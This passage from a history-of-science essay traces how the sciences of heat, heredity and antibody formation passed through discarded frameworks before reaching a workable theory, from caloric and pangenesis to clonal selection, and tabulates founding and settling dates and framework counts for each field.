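Each group gains vis viva from its hotter neighbour and loses it to its cooler one. If temperature is proportional to vis viva and the groups are very small, this becomes the heat conduction equation that Joseph Fourier had published in 1822. Ampère conceded that replacing vis viva with the quantity of caloric gives the same result.

Brush gives a lot of evidence that the wave theory was popular. In 1834 an English author remarked that the "once prevalent doctrine" of material caloric had given way. By 1841 a French textbook writer was insisting that teachers use the wave theory because research had established it. Brush thinks historians forgot this partly because of two papers by William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin. In 1849 Thomson wrote that almost everyone believed in the conservation of caloric, and in 1851 he wrote that Davy had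 established that heat is motion, which would date the discovery to 1799. Depending on which paper they read, readers concluded that the caloric theory had lasted until 1849 or had ended fifty years earlier, and both accounts leave out the wave theory.

Despite Brush's article, Young (2015), in *Heat, work and subtle fluids*, still writes that virtually all scientists believed in caloric throughout the first half of the nineteenth century. There is some evidence for this. The Royal Society rejected several papers by James Joule, the caloric theory's most determined opponent, and Joule complained that his colleagues were so attached to the idea of a heat fluid that nearly all of them denied that friction in a liquid could produce heat. But Brush cites dozens of textbooks and articles from the 1830s and 1840s, which are a better guide to general opinion than the complaints of one scientist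 who had trouble getting published. Brush allows that Thomson may have been right about engineers.

It is less clear that the wave theory guided much research. Brush found nobody who went beyond Ampère and derived a numerical prediction different from the caloric theory's, and he notes that by some modern standards the wave theory was not a distinct theory. But several people who helped discover the conservation of energy, including the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, drew on it, so I think it just qualifies for the strict count.

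Someone counting carefully in 1969 would probably have found only one discarded framework, caloric. Brush's article adds a second, which lowers the average time per framework from 90 years to 45 over the same period. Anyone who relies on standard histories is likely to miss some frameworks, because textbook writers have little reason to describe a theory that left no equations.

### Joule's paddle-wheel

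If heat is motion, a given amount of work should always produce the same amount of heat. Joule, who came from a family of brewers near Manchester, tested this and did many of his experiments in his cellar. His early results with electric machines varied discouragingly, from 587 to 1,040 foot-pounds of work to warm a pound of water by 1°F. One foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot.

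Joule, in *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1850), describes a much better method. Two lead weights of about 29 pounds each hung from strings that turned a brass paddle-wheel in a copper vessel of water. The weights fell about 63 inches, and Joule wound them up and let them fall again, twenty times in 35 minutes. This warmed the water by little more than half a degree, so he needed thermometers that he could read to one two-hundredth of a degree. He also ran trials with the paddle still, to find out how much heat came from the air in the room. His averages for forty experiments work out as follows:

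- Work: 57.62 pounds, after allowing for friction in the pulleys, fell a total of 105.0 feet, which is 6,050 foot-pounds. The springiness of the string added 17, making 6,067.
- Heat: the water, vessel and paddle were equivalent to 13.924 pounds of water and warmed by 0.5632°F, which is the same as warming 7.842 pounds by 1°F.
- Result: 6,067 ÷ 7.842 = about 773.6 foot-pounds.

Friction in mercury and between iron discs gave very similar results. After a further small correction, Joule settled on 772, less than 1 per cent below the modern value of 778. He also calculated a figure of 1,034 from Rumford's remark that one horse could have turned the cannon, so Rumford's paper had contained a rough answer for half a century.

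Joule originally concluded that friction turns work into heat, but the Royal Society made him remove the sentence. The referee, identified by his handwriting as Michael Faraday, objected that a constant ratio does not prove that one thing becomes the other. He was right that the ratio alone was not proof, since friction might always release the same amount of a hidden fluid for the same amount of work. But the fluid should then run out eventually, and Rumford had seen no sign of this.

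### How Clausius and Thomson kept Carnot's result

Joule's work seemed to contradict Carnot's. According to Joule, an engine uses up heat when it does work, but Carnot's proof required all the heat to reach the condenser. Thomson heard Joule speak in Oxford in 1847 and was impressed, but he could not see how both men could be right.

In 1850 the German physicist Rudolf Clausius showed that Carnot's conclusion could survive without caloric. Part of the heat from the boiler becomes work, he said, and only the rest reaches the condenser. This means that Carnot's proof needs repair. Take the same two engines as before, now measuring heat and work in the same units:

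| | Heat from boiler | Work | Heat to condenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor's engine | 100 taken | 40 produced | 60 added |
| Reversible engine, run backwards | 100 returned | 30 used | 70 removed |
| Both together | 0 | 10 produced | 10 removed |

The ten units of work now come from heat in the condenser, so Joule's principle allows them and Carnot's objection fails. Clausius therefore added the principle that no machine can carry heat from a colder body to a hotter one without outside help. Thomson, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1851), used an equivalent rule, that no machine can get work by cooling something below the temperature of the coldest object around it. Otherwise, he pointed out, an engine could run by cooling the sea. The inventor's engine breaks this rule, so Carnot was right that no engine can do better than a reversible one. Thomson had found his proof independently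 but credited Clausius with being first.

Joule's principle and this new one became the first and second laws of thermodynamics. Together they limit the share of heat that any engine can turn into work. In modern terms, that limit is 1 − *T*c/*T*h, where *T*h and *T*c are the temperatures of the boiler and condenser measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 26 per cent, whatever the engine's design.

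The laws work without any detailed picture of what heat is. The kinetic theory of gases, which Joule, Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell revived after 1848, provided such a picture. In this theory the molecules of a gas move freely and collide, their impacts cause its pressure, and its temperature depends on their average energy of motion. This differs from both Rumford's vibrations and Ampère's waves, and it gave the ether no part in ordinary heat. John James Waterston, a Scottish scientist, had sent the Royal Society a detailed version in 1845, but the referees rejected it and it lay in the archives until 1891. Later physicists used the motion of molecules to explain why the second law is overwhelmingly likely to hold, which made no difference to calculations about engines.

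### The count for heat

Physicists had settled the relation between heat and work by about 1850, but not the theory of radiant heat. Those who believed in the ether could not explain why it did not absorb energy from hot bodies, and they had no correct formula for the bodies' radiation until Max Planck found one in 1900. Including radiation would therefore move the settling date fifty years later.

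The founding date of 1760 is rounded. Black was teaching latent heat by the late 1750s and measured it in about 1761. Counting from Lavoisier's 1777 papers instead would shorten the wait from 90 years to 73. The acceptance date is a rough estimate. The Royal Society gave Joule a medal in 1852 but not its highest award until 1870, and Brush lists an American textbook that still favoured caloric in 1860.

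On a strict count, the science of heat went through two frameworks before thermodynamics, caloric and the wave theory. A looser count gives five, adding Irvine's theory of capacities, the view of Bacon, Newton and Davy that heat is the vibration of particles, and a hybrid published by Philip Kelland in 1837, in which heat was a fluid that travelled partly as waves. The looser count doesn't include each of Laplace's revisions.

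The main entry starts in 1760 because researchers could not measure heat and argue about it in numbers until Black. If Bacon's idea already guided research in the seventeenth century, the start moves to 1620 and the wait grows to 230 years. The strict count then includes vibrating particles and rises to three, and the average time per framework goes up from 45 years to about 77.

| Case | Founding date | Settling date | Acceptance date | Founding to settling | Founding to acceptance | Strict count | Loose count |
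|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | about 1760 | 1850 | about 1860 | 90 years | about 100 years | 2 | 5 |
| Heat, starting with Bacon | 1620 | 1850 | about 1860 | 230 years | about 240 years | 3 | 5 |

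## Heredity: from pangenesis to the gene

The start of theorizing about heredity is hard to date because naturalists did not treat heredity as a separate question until the nineteenth century. Staffan Müller-Wille and Hans-Jörg Rheinberger explain why in their introduction to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *A Cultural History of Heredity III* (2005). Everyone knew that children resemble their parents, but naturalists thought that parents made each child afresh. They believed the likeness arose because similar causes were at work each time, at conception, in the womb and even during breastfeeding, so no special substance had to pass between generations. "Heredity" was a legal word for the inheritance of property until the early nineteenth century, when doctors began to borrow it.

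The count here starts in 1868, when Charles Darwin published a theory meant to cover all of heredity. Breeders, doctors and naturalists had each dealt with their own part of the subject, and the parts became one biological problem only around the middle of the nineteenth century. A historian could instead start with Buffon, Maupertuis and Kant, who wrote about inherited traits in the second half of the eighteenth century. Starting in about 1750 would add more than a century to the wait for a workable theory.

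### Hereditary particles

Darwin's theory of evolution required variations to be inheritable, but according to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he had no explanation of inheritance when he wrote *On the Origin of Species*. He later proposed a theory he called *pangenesis*, in which every cell in the body throws off minute particles called gemmules. The gemmules spread through the body, multiply, and collect in the eggs and sperm. In the embryo, they develop into cells like those they came from.

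Pangenesis explained a lot. According to the theory, a salamander can regrow a leg because gemmules from leg cells are present all over its body, and a child can resemble a grandparent because gemmules may lie dormant for a generation. If use or disuse changes an organ, the organ sheds changed gemmules, and the offspring inherit the change. Darwin and many of his contemporaries believed that such changes were often inherited, but they were mostly wrong.

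Some historians assumed that Darwin invented pangenesis to defend evolution against attacks by William Thomson and another physicist in 1867 and 1868. Olby (1963), in *Charles Darwin's manuscript of pangenesis*, showed that Darwin had written up the theory and sent it to his friend Thomas Huxley by May 1865. That would move the founding date back three years, but pangenesis could hardly guide the field before it was published.

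Darwin's cousin Francis Galton liked pangenesis and decided to test it. If gemmules travel in the blood, he reasoned, a rabbit with another breed's blood should have some offspring that look like that breed. He transfused blood from other rabbits into silver-greys and then bred them, but they produced no mongrels. In 1871 he announced that pangenesis, as he understood it, was incorrect. Darwin replied in *Nature* that he had "not said one word about the blood". He pointed out that plants and single-celled animals have none, so blood could not be essential to the theory. This was a fair point, but it did not impress Karl Pearson, who notes in *Life of Francis Galton* that Darwin had followed the experiments closely and suggested changes to them, apparently without ever warning Galton that blood was irrelevant.

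Galton then proposed that a fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary particles, which he called the *stirp*. A few of them develop into the body and the rest stay latent. Galton compared this to an election with many candidates for each seat (Pence 2022, *Of Stirps and Chromosomes*). In the first version of the theory, only the latent particles normally passed to the next generation. This made it hard to explain why children resemble their parents, since the particles that had shaped a parent's body were not passed on. Galton later quietly dropped this restriction.

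In 1884 the Swiss botanist Carl von Nägeli distinguished a hereditary substance, the idioplasm, from the rest of the body's material. The German zoologist August Weismann held that the fertilised egg's *germ-plasm* doubles, and that one share builds the body while the other is set aside for its eggs or sperm. On this view, changes to the body cannot reach the offspring. In 1889 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries revived Darwin's particles as *pangenes*, with one kind for each hereditary characteristic, but held that they do not travel between cells.

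Nobody could detect any of these particles or test what they did. The English biologist William Bateson complained in 1902 that no hypothesis had helped "in the slightest degree to penetrate beyond what we see". The American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan later attributed this failure to theorists' freedom to give the particles any properties they liked, which let them explain anything. Novick and Scholl quote him with approval in *Presume It Not*.

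### The law of ancestral heredity

Galton had meanwhile found a way to study heredity without knowing what the particles were, by measuring relatives and looking for statistical patterns. His *law of ancestral heredity*, published in full in 1897, treats each person as a sum of contributions from all their ancestors. The two parents together contribute a half, the four grandparents a quarter, the eight great-grandparents an eighth, and so on, adding up to one.

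Suppose a man's parents are on average 4 inches taller than is usual for their sex, his grandparents 2 inches taller, and his earlier ancestors of ordinary height. The law predicts that he will be ½ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 2½ inches taller than average.

Pearson and the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon built a school of research, *biometry*, on this kind of work. Weldon also followed the research on chromosomes and tried to derive patterns of inheritance from them, though he never completed the mathematics. Pence shows that the usual account is therefore unfair in saying the biometricians were so absorbed in statistics that they ignored what biologists were learning about cells.

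### Mendel's peas

The theory that eventually replaced both the particles and the ancestral law began with Gregor Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno, Czech Republic). Mendel explains in *Experiments in Plant Hybridization* that he wanted to count the different forms that appear among the descendants of hybrids, which nobody had done properly. He obtained 34 varieties of pea, tested them for two years and kept 22 that bred true. He then studied seven traits, each with two clear alternatives, such as round or angular seeds. To cross two varieties, he opened a flower bud early, pulled out its pollen-bearing stamens with forceps and dusted it with pollen from the other variety.

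When Mendel crossed round-seeded with angular-seeded plants, all the hybrid seeds were round. He called the round form *dominant* and the angular form *recessive*. He then grew the hybrids and let them fertilise themselves, and the angular form came back. The first ten plants produced 336 round seeds and 101 angular, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. Ten plants from a similar cross for seed colour produced 355 yellow and 123 green, or 2.9 to 1. Single plants varied a lot. One had 43 round seeds and 2 angular, and another had 14 and 15. But the average for all seven characters was 2.98 to 1.

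The ratio follows if each hybrid carries one element for round seeds, *A*, and one for angular seeds, *a*, and puts only one of them into each egg or pollen grain. In modern notation:

| | Pollen with *A* | Pollen with *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Egg with *A* | *AA*, round | *Aa*, round |
| Egg with *a* | *Aa*, round | *aa*, angular |

The four combinations are equally likely, so three seeds in four should be round. Two of the three round combinations are hybrids, so two-thirds of the round seeds should grow into plants that again produce both kinds of seed, and one-third should breed true. Mendel grew the next generation to check. He found ratios of hybrid to true-breeding plants of 1.93 to 1 for shape and 2.13 to 1 for colour, close to the expected 2 to 1.

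The angular seeds are the hardest to explain under the ancestral law. Their parents were round, and so were half of their grandparents. Yet when Mendel grew them, all their descendants were angular, so their round ancestors no longer affected seed shape.

### Thirty-four years of neglect

Mendel presented his results in February and March 1865, a few months before Darwin sent his account of pangenesis to Huxley, and published them in 1866. He ordered forty offprints and sent copies to botanists around Europe, but almost nobody used his work until 1900.

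Vyskot and Siroky (2022), in *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth*, think Mendel's paper was probably overlooked because biologists were not used to mathematics. They reject the popular explanation that the journal was too obscure, since publishing with a local society was normal at the time and the Brünn newspapers praised the lectures. A few later authors cited the paper, including Wilhelm Focke, who summarised the experiments in a book that Darwin owned. According to *Mendel and Darwin*, the pages with the summaries are still uncut in Darwin's copy.

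Shan (2018), in *Kuhn's "wrong turning" and legacy today*, emphasises that Mendel was studying how pea hybrids develop over several generations, not trying to explain heredity in general. *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement* reproduces an 1861 newspaper report that describes Mendel's aim as better vegetables and flowers. In 1900 the botanists de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak drew attention to Mendel's paper while working on problems of their own. De Vries wanted to test his pangenes, and Correns had started by asking whether foreign pollen directly affects the fruit and seed. In Shan's view, the "rediscovery" was the first time anyone applied Mendel's methods to the study of heredity.

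This explains much of the delay, but at least one leading theorist, Nägeli, knew about Mendel's results. He corresponded with Mendel for seven years, distrusted the pea results and encouraged him to work on hawkweeds. These were a bad choice, because their seeds usually form without fertilisation and grow into copies of the mother plant. Nägeli then published his own general theory of heredity in 1884, apparently without seeing that Mendel's results had any bearing on it.

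The counting rules require a full statement of the theory, so Mendel's paper does not count as the settling date. If it did, genetics would have reached its workable theory two years before its founding date. Mendel had shown how seven characters are inherited in peas, but he did not know where in the cell his elements were or whether inheritance followed the same rules in other species. Still, the central part of the theory was in print for 34 years before the field took it up. A biologist asked in 1880 how close the field was to a workable theory would not have known that this part already existed.

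### From chromosomes to Morgan's flies

Chromosomes are threadlike structures in the cell nucleus. In 1902 and 1903 the American biologist Walter Sutton traced them through the cell divisions that produce a grasshopper's sperm. Chromosomes come in pairs, one from each parent, and each sperm receives one member of each pair. Mendel's elements behave the same way, so Sutton proposed that the chromosomes carry them. Theodor Boveri in Germany reached the same conclusion independently.

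Morgan, who later led the group that established the theory, still had two objections in 1910. He could not see how the elements would separate cleanly if paired chromosomes mixed when they lined up. There are also many more traits than chromosomes, so traits should be inherited in a few large groups, and he saw no evidence of this. He became more sympathetic to the theory after the Belgian biologist Frans Janssens reported that paired chromosomes exchange segments. This *crossing-over* would allow traits on the same chromosome to sometimes be inherited separately. In 1913 Morgan's student Alfred Sturtevant used it to map genes, as Mendel's elements were by then called, reasoning that the more often two genes separate, the further apart they should lie on the chromosome.

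The group published the full theory in *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity* (1915). Morgan conceded in the preface that readers might object to its emphasis on chromosomes.

Calvin Bridges, another member of the group, supplied the best evidence in 1916. A female fruit fly has two X chromosomes, while a male has one X and one Y. The gene for white eyes is on the X and is recessive to the one for red. If a white-eyed female mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes, because they get an X with the gene for red from their father. The sons normally have white eyes, because their only X comes from their mother. But in these crosses a few daughters had white eyes and a few sons had red.

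Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes failed to separate, so that some eggs had both and some had neither. A white-eyed daughter would then have two X chromosomes from her mother and a Y from her father. He examined such daughters under the microscope and found that they always had this combination. The exceptional flies also had the same parents as their normal siblings and differed from them only in where their X chromosomes came from, so he could rule out the rest of the egg as the cause. Novick and Scholl cite the historian Stephen Brush's finding that many geneticists considered this the most definitive proof of the chromosome theory.

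### Fisher's reconciliation with biometry

Mendel's rules applied neatly to round and angular peas, but human height varies continuously. Biometricians thought such continuous differences were the important ones in evolution, whereas Bateson, who became Mendel's chief advocate in Britain, emphasised sudden jumps. Bateson and the biometrician Weldon had already quarrelled about this in the 1890s, in increasingly bitter letters to *Nature* about the origin of garden flowers. *Darwinians at War* notes that Bateson, Weldon and Pearson all considered whether the two approaches were compatible, but none accepted that they were.

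In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in detail that they were. A simple example gives the idea. Suppose three genes affect a plant's height, and each copy of the "tall" form adds one inch. If two plants that are hybrid for all three genes are crossed, their offspring can inherit anywhere from no tall copies to six:

| Inches added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
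| Offspring out of 64 | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

This is already close to the bell-shaped curve that biometricians found when they measured people. With dozens of genes and some differences in diet, the steps disappear.

Fisher also worked out how similar relatives should be. A child gets half of each parent's genes, so the correlation should be ½ between parent and child and ¼ between grandparent and grandchild, if the effects of genes simply add up, people choose partners at random, and the environment makes no difference. He then allowed for dominance and for the tendency of tall people to marry each other. His approach also explains why the ancestral law had seemed to work. Grandparents contribute genes only through the parents, but a parent's height is only a rough guide to their genes, so knowing the grandparents' heights improves a guess about what the parents passed on.

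### What DNA changed

Morgan's group could locate a gene but didn't know what it was made of. The first clue came in 1928 from Frederick Griffith, a British pathologist studying the bacteria that cause pneumonia. One form has a smooth capsule and is dangerous, and the other is rough and harmless. When he injected mice with live rough bacteria and dead smooth ones, some of the rough bacteria turned into the smooth form. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues identified the substance responsible as DNA.

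Most researchers had expected genes to be made of protein because they thought DNA was too simple, and they suspected that Avery's DNA samples were impure. His group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA but not protein stopped the transformation. They eventually reduced the protein to at most 0.02 per cent, and the DNA still transformed bacteria. At a symposium in 1954, a critic suggested that the DNA might only be protecting a tiny amount of active protein. But by then most biologists were convinced, partly because Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase had shown in 1952 that viruses put their DNA into bacteria and leave their protein outside.

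In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA, which showed how a gene could be copied. The structure also changed what biologists meant by a gene. Morgan's group had pictured genes as beads on a string, but a gene turned out to be a long stretch of a molecule, and crossing-over can cut that stretch in the middle.

Mendel's ratios and the chromosome maps still held after all this, and research on DNA explained some of the details. In wrinkled peas, an extra piece of DNA disables a gene for an enzyme that helps make starch. The seeds therefore hold more sugar and water, and wrinkle when they dry. One working copy of the gene is enough to prevent this, so the round form is dominant. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022) report in *Mendel* that biologists had characterised the genes for four of Mendel's seven characters at the molecular level.

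If the goal is to predict the results of crosses, 1915 is a good date for when the theory was settled. Anyone who wanted to rewrite a gene chemically had to wait until at least 1953, 85 years after Darwin proposed pangenesis.

### The theory Darwin did not think of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford uses pangenesis to argue that scientists often fail to think of the theory that is later accepted. In pangenesis, the cells of a parent's body produce gemmules, which produce the child's body. In modern genetics, parent and child are alike because both develop from shared genetic material. Stanford (2006), in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, calls this a common-cause mechanism. It fitted the evidence of the time about as well as pangenesis did, but Darwin never recognised it as a serious option, even when Galton presented a version of it.

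Scientists who choose a theory by eliminating its rivals can go badly wrong if the right one is not on their list. Stanford argues that today's scientists have better theories than Darwin did but may be no better at imagining alternatives. His worry is about scientists' ability to think of theories, while the more familiar worry is that present theories will fail because past ones did.

Novick and Scholl reply that Darwin was not typical, since he was privately sure of pangenesis and other biologists were not. The critic George Henry Lewes agreed in 1868 that it explained more than any earlier attempt, but objected that every part of it was an inference. The Italian botanist Federico Delpino listed its unknowns, beginning with the existence of the gemmules. Both wanted independent evidence that gemmules existed and could do what Darwin claimed. No one ever found such evidence for gemmules,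 but Bridges had it for X chromosomes, because he could see them and compare flies that differed only in which ones they had.

This is a good defence of genetics, and it shows that a community can recognise a weak theory without hindsight. It is less helpful for forecasting, because Lewes knew that pangenesis was unproven but could not have said what would replace it or how many more theories would come first. Experts in any field may be right that their current ideas are provisional and still have no way to know how many new ones the field will go through.

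### The count for heredity

The strict count is two frameworks. The ancestral law counts because it guided the biometricians' research until Mendelian genetics absorbed what was useful in it. The theories of hereditary particles are harder to classify, but together they count as one framework. Pangenesis alone probably did not guide a whole community, since most biologists rejected it, but the broader idea of particles with whatever properties heredity seemed to require guided much work between 1868 and 1900.

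Treating genes as an improved version of the same particles would lower the count to one. Using Stanford's distinction between particles made by the body and particles passed down in the germ cells would raise it to three.

On a loose count, heredity research went through six frameworks before it had a workable theory: Darwin's gemmules, Galton's stirp, Nägeli's idioplasm, Weismann's germ-plasm, de Vries's pangenes and the ancestral law. Herbert Spencer's 1864 theory, which Darwin acknowledged was similar to his own, would make seven.

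The acceptance date is approximate because most American geneticists accepted the chromosome theory by about 1920 and most British ones by about 1925. Moving the settling date to 1918 to include Fisher's work on continuous traits would lengthen the wait from 47 years to 50.

| Case | Founding date | Settling date | Acceptance date | Founding to settling | Founding to acceptance | Strict count | Loose count |
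|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heredity | 1868 | 1915 | about 1925 | 47 years | about 57 years | 2 | 6 |

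## Immunology: how the body makes antibodies

Unlike biologists, who overlooked the central idea of genetics for 34 years, immunologists knew the central idea of their theory of antibodies almost from the start. They abandoned it for what seemed good reasons and came back to it in the 1950s, which makes the frameworks they discarded harder to count.

Immunology also covers allergy, transplants and other topics, so the count here is limited to the question of how the body can make an antibody to fit almost any foreign substance. An *antibody* is a protein in the blood that binds to a particular target. An *antigen* is a substance that causes the body to make antibodies against it. *Lymphocytes*, a kind of white blood cell, make antibodies, but nobody knew this in the nineteenth century.

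In 1890 Emil von Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato reported that serum from animals immunised against diphtheria helped other animals fight the disease. The result supported researchers who argued that substances in the blood, rather than cells, defend the body. Hans Buchner suggested that the body turns the toxin itself into the antitoxin, which would explain why each antitoxin matches its toxin. But Fischer points out in *Theories of Antibody Formation* (1964) that one molecule of toxin can lead to hundreds or thousands of molecules of antitoxin, so the toxin can't be the raw material.

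### Ehrlich's side-chains

In 1897 the German physician Paul Ehrlich published the first lasting theory, while working out how to measure the strength of diphtheria antitoxin. He had noticed that an old sample of toxin killed fewer guinea pigs than it had when fresh, yet took just as much antitoxin to neutralise. Ehrlich concluded that a toxin molecule has one part that binds and another that poisons, and that only the poisonous part decays. The binding part fits the antitoxin as a key fits a lock.

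Ehrlich gave the fullest version of his theory in a London lecture in 1900, which Forsdyke (1999) reprints in *Theoretical Immunology*. He supposed that cells have chemical groups called side-chains that take up food, and that a toxin may happen to fit one of these and block it. In his account, the cell then grows replacements but makes too many, as injured tissue often does. When it has more side-chains than it can carry, it sheds the surplus into the blood as antibodies.

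Ehrlich had some evidence for this. Ground-up guinea-pig brain binds tetanus toxin so firmly that injecting an animal with the mixture does it no harm, which suggested that brain cells carry something like an antitoxin. Healthy horses also often have diphtheria antitoxin in their blood, even though horses never catch diphtheria.

Ehrlich also saw a problem with his theory. European animals could make antibodies against ricin and abrin, poisons from tropical plants, and he thought it absurd that they should carry side-chains designed for substances they would never meet. *The Origins of the Clonal Selection Theory of Immunity* (Forsdyke, 1995) cites this passage as evidence that Ehrlich had discredited his own theory. That is a little harsh, because Ehrlich raised the point to argue that side-chains must have an everyday use and fit poisons only by chance. But this answer works only if the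 number of different antibodies an animal can make is fairly small.

The range of substances that animals could make antibodies against turned out to be enormous. It included harmless ones, such as egg white and the red blood cells of other species. In the 1920s Karl Landsteiner attached small synthetic chemicals to proteins, injected them into animals, and obtained antibodies that bound to the chemicals. Fischer writes that the number of possible targets seemed to depend only on "the chemist's industry and imagination". No cell could need a food receptor for each of them, so most immunologists gave up Ehrlich's theory.

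Landsteiner's evidence was good, but the conclusion drawn from it assumed that each target needs its own antibody. *The Quest for Antibodies and Other Acquired Immune Receptors* (De Lerma Barbaro, Balkhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American immunologist David Talmage later questioned this assumption. An antibody also binds, more weakly, to substances that resemble its main target. Talmage argued that a few thousand kinds of antibody, combined in different mixtures, could therefore distinguish an almost unlimited number of antigens.

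### Antigens as templates

If the body could not hold all its antibodies in advance, the antigen might supply the design for each one. In 1930 Friedrich Breinl and Felix Haurowitz proposed that an antigen enters the cells that make antibodies and acts as a template. They thought the cell builds a protein next to the antigen, using the amino acids that best fit the antigen's surface. Jerome Alexander and Stuart Mudd independently had much the same idea.

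The American chemist Linus Pauling simplified the theory in 1940. He assumed that all antibodies consist of the same chain of amino acids and differ only in how the chain folds. In his account, a new chain folds around the antigen, keeps that shape and floats away. This explained how an animal could make an antibody against a chemical that no animal had ever met, without a stock of designs. Soderqvist (1994) writes in *Darwinian Overtones* that template theories dominated the subject from the mid-1930s.

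They explained the variety of antibodies much better than they explained how the immune system behaves. The Australian virologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet listed several of the problems in 1941:

- A second injection of the same antigen produces far more antibody than the first. A template should work equally well both times.
- The body can go on making an antibody long after the antigen has disappeared, and so without any template.
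- The descendants of the cells that met the antigen also make the antibody.

The template theory also did not explain why antibodies made late in an immune response bind more tightly than early ones, or why the body normally makes no antibodies against its own proteins, even though any of them could serve as a template. Immunologists call this lack of response to the body's own proteins *tolerance*.

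In 1949 Burnet and Frank Fenner tried to repair the theory by proposing that the antigen alters an enzyme, which then makes the antibody, copies itself and passes to the cell's descendants. Antibody production could then continue after the antigen was gone. To explain why the body tolerates its own cells, they suggested that these cells carry "self-markers" that an animal learns to recognise before birth. If so, an animal exposed to foreign cells as an embryo should accept them later. Ray Owen had already found that some twin cattle, whose blood had mixed in the womb, each kept some of the other's blood cells for life. Peter Medawar and his colleagues then exposed embryos to cells from a donor, and after birth the animals accepted skin grafts from that donor.

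Burnet and Medawar shared the 1960 Nobel Prize for this work on tolerance. By then Burnet had given up the enzyme theory, the framework from which he had made his most famous successful prediction.

### Jerne's selection theory

Niels Jerne, who worked at the Danish State Serum Institute in Copenhagen, made a more radical change. He later recalled starting from the one property all antigens share, which is that they attach to antibodies. If attachment starts antibody production, some antibodies must exist before the antigen arrives. Jerne thought a million different shapes would be enough. A millilitre of blood contains about 10¹⁷ molecules of the protein that antibodies are made of, so it could hold an average of 10¹¹ copies of each shape. Soderqvist warns that this recollection is not a reliable record of how Jerne found the theory, but the arithmetic answers the main objection to Ehrlich.

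In *The Natural-Selection Theory of Antibody Formation* (1955), Jerne proposed that the body constantly makes antibodies in an enormous variety of shapes. In his theory, an antigen in the blood binds to the few that fit it. A scavenging cell swallows the antigen with these antibodies attached, and the body makes more of the same kind. After a first injection the blood contains more antibodies that fit, so the second response is stronger. Antibodies also improve during a response, because the antigen keeps binding to those that fit best.

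Jerne's theory required the body to copy antibodies, which are proteins, but molecular biologists were coming to believe that genes determine the structure of proteins and that a protein cannot serve as the pattern for more of itself. When Jerne described the theory to James Watson, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, Watson is said to have replied, "It stinks." The American geneticist Joshua Lederberg wrote to Jerne in December 1955 to offer his support, and mentioned hearing that the idea was not far from Ehrlich's.

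### Clonal selection

Burnet puzzled over why Jerne's theory was "so attractive, though obviously wrong", as Soderqvist quotes him. In 1957 he and Talmage separately found the same way to fix it, which was to have the antigen select cells instead of antibodies. Burnet's version, the *clonal selection theory*, works like this:

1. As lymphocytes develop, a random genetic process commits each one to a single kind of antibody, which it carries on its surface as a receptor.
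2. Lymphocytes whose receptors fit the body's own substances die before they mature.
3. When an antigen enters the body, it binds to the few lymphocytes that fit it.
4. Those lymphocytes divide repeatedly, and each produces a *clone*, a family of identical cells.
5. Some members of the clone release antibody into the blood, and others survive to respond next time.

Suppose ten lymphocytes fit a new virus. After ten rounds of division, each has 1,024 descendants, or about 10,000 in all. Even if nine-tenths die once the infection is over, the virus will meet about 1,000 suitable cells next time instead of ten. This is how the theory explains why the second response is faster and stronger, and why it doesn't require any antigen left over from the first infection. Proteins don't have to copy themselves, because cells copy their genes when they divide.

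Burnet published the theory in the *Australian Journal of Science*, partly so that few people in America or England would see it if it was wrong. Forsdyke argues that Talmage deserves credit for having the idea first, but Burnet and Talmage both published in 1957, so the settling date is the same.

| | Ehrlich, 1897 | Pauling, 1940 | Jerne, 1955 | Burnet, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the antigen arrives | Cells carry side-chains that fit it | There is no antibody that fits it | A few antibodies in the blood fit it | A few lymphocytes have receptors that fit it |
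| What the antigen does | Blocks side-chains, so the cell makes too many | Gives the antibody its shape | Carries fitting antibodies to cells that reproduce them | Makes the fitting lymphocytes multiply |
| Kinds of antibody per cell | Possibly many | Possibly many | Possibly many | One |

### Testing one cell at a time

Researchers could test the theory in the last row of the table. Gustav Nossal, a young doctor who had just joined Burnet's laboratory at the Walter and Eliza Hall Institute, told Burnet that he couldn't prove the theory but had "a natty way of disproving it", according to the institute's account, *one cell one antibody*. The theory would be wrong if a single cell ever made two different antibodies.

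Lederberg was about to visit the institute and knew how to handle single bacteria, so he and Nossal did the experiment together. They immunised rats against two strains of *Salmonella* at once, took cells from the rats' lymph nodes and put each cell in its own tiny droplet. Later they added a few live bacteria from one strain and then from the other. Antibodies against a strain stop its bacteria from swimming, which is visible under a microscope. In their 1958 results, every cell that stopped bacteria stopped only one strain. Over four years Nossal and his colleagues examined 3,628 such cells and found only two that acted against both strains.

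Melvin Cohn and Edwin Lennox obtained a different result. In *Genes and Antibodies*, Lederberg (1959) reported that they had convincing evidence that some rabbit cells made antibodies against two viruses. He suggested that the timing of the injections might explain this, because immunising an animal against one antigen and then the other could favour rare cells able to make both antibodies. He concluded that it was not yet possible to choose between template and selection theories.

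This view was reasonable because the experiment tested clonal selection more severely than it tested its rivals. A supporter of templates could reply that each cell had taken in only one of the two antigens. Nossal and Gordon Ada tested this possibility by giving rats a highly radioactive antigen and looking for it inside 216 cells that were making antibodies against it. They could have detected a few molecules per cell but on average found none, so there was nothing in the cells to act as a template.

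Chemists also undermined Pauling's version by finding that antibodies differ in their amino acids. He had assumed that they all consist of the same chain. Studies of another protein, the enzyme ribonuclease, showed that the order of its amino acids determines how it folds. If the same is true of antibodies, a cell needs different genetic instructions to make each kind, and an antigen can't provide them by bending a finished chain.

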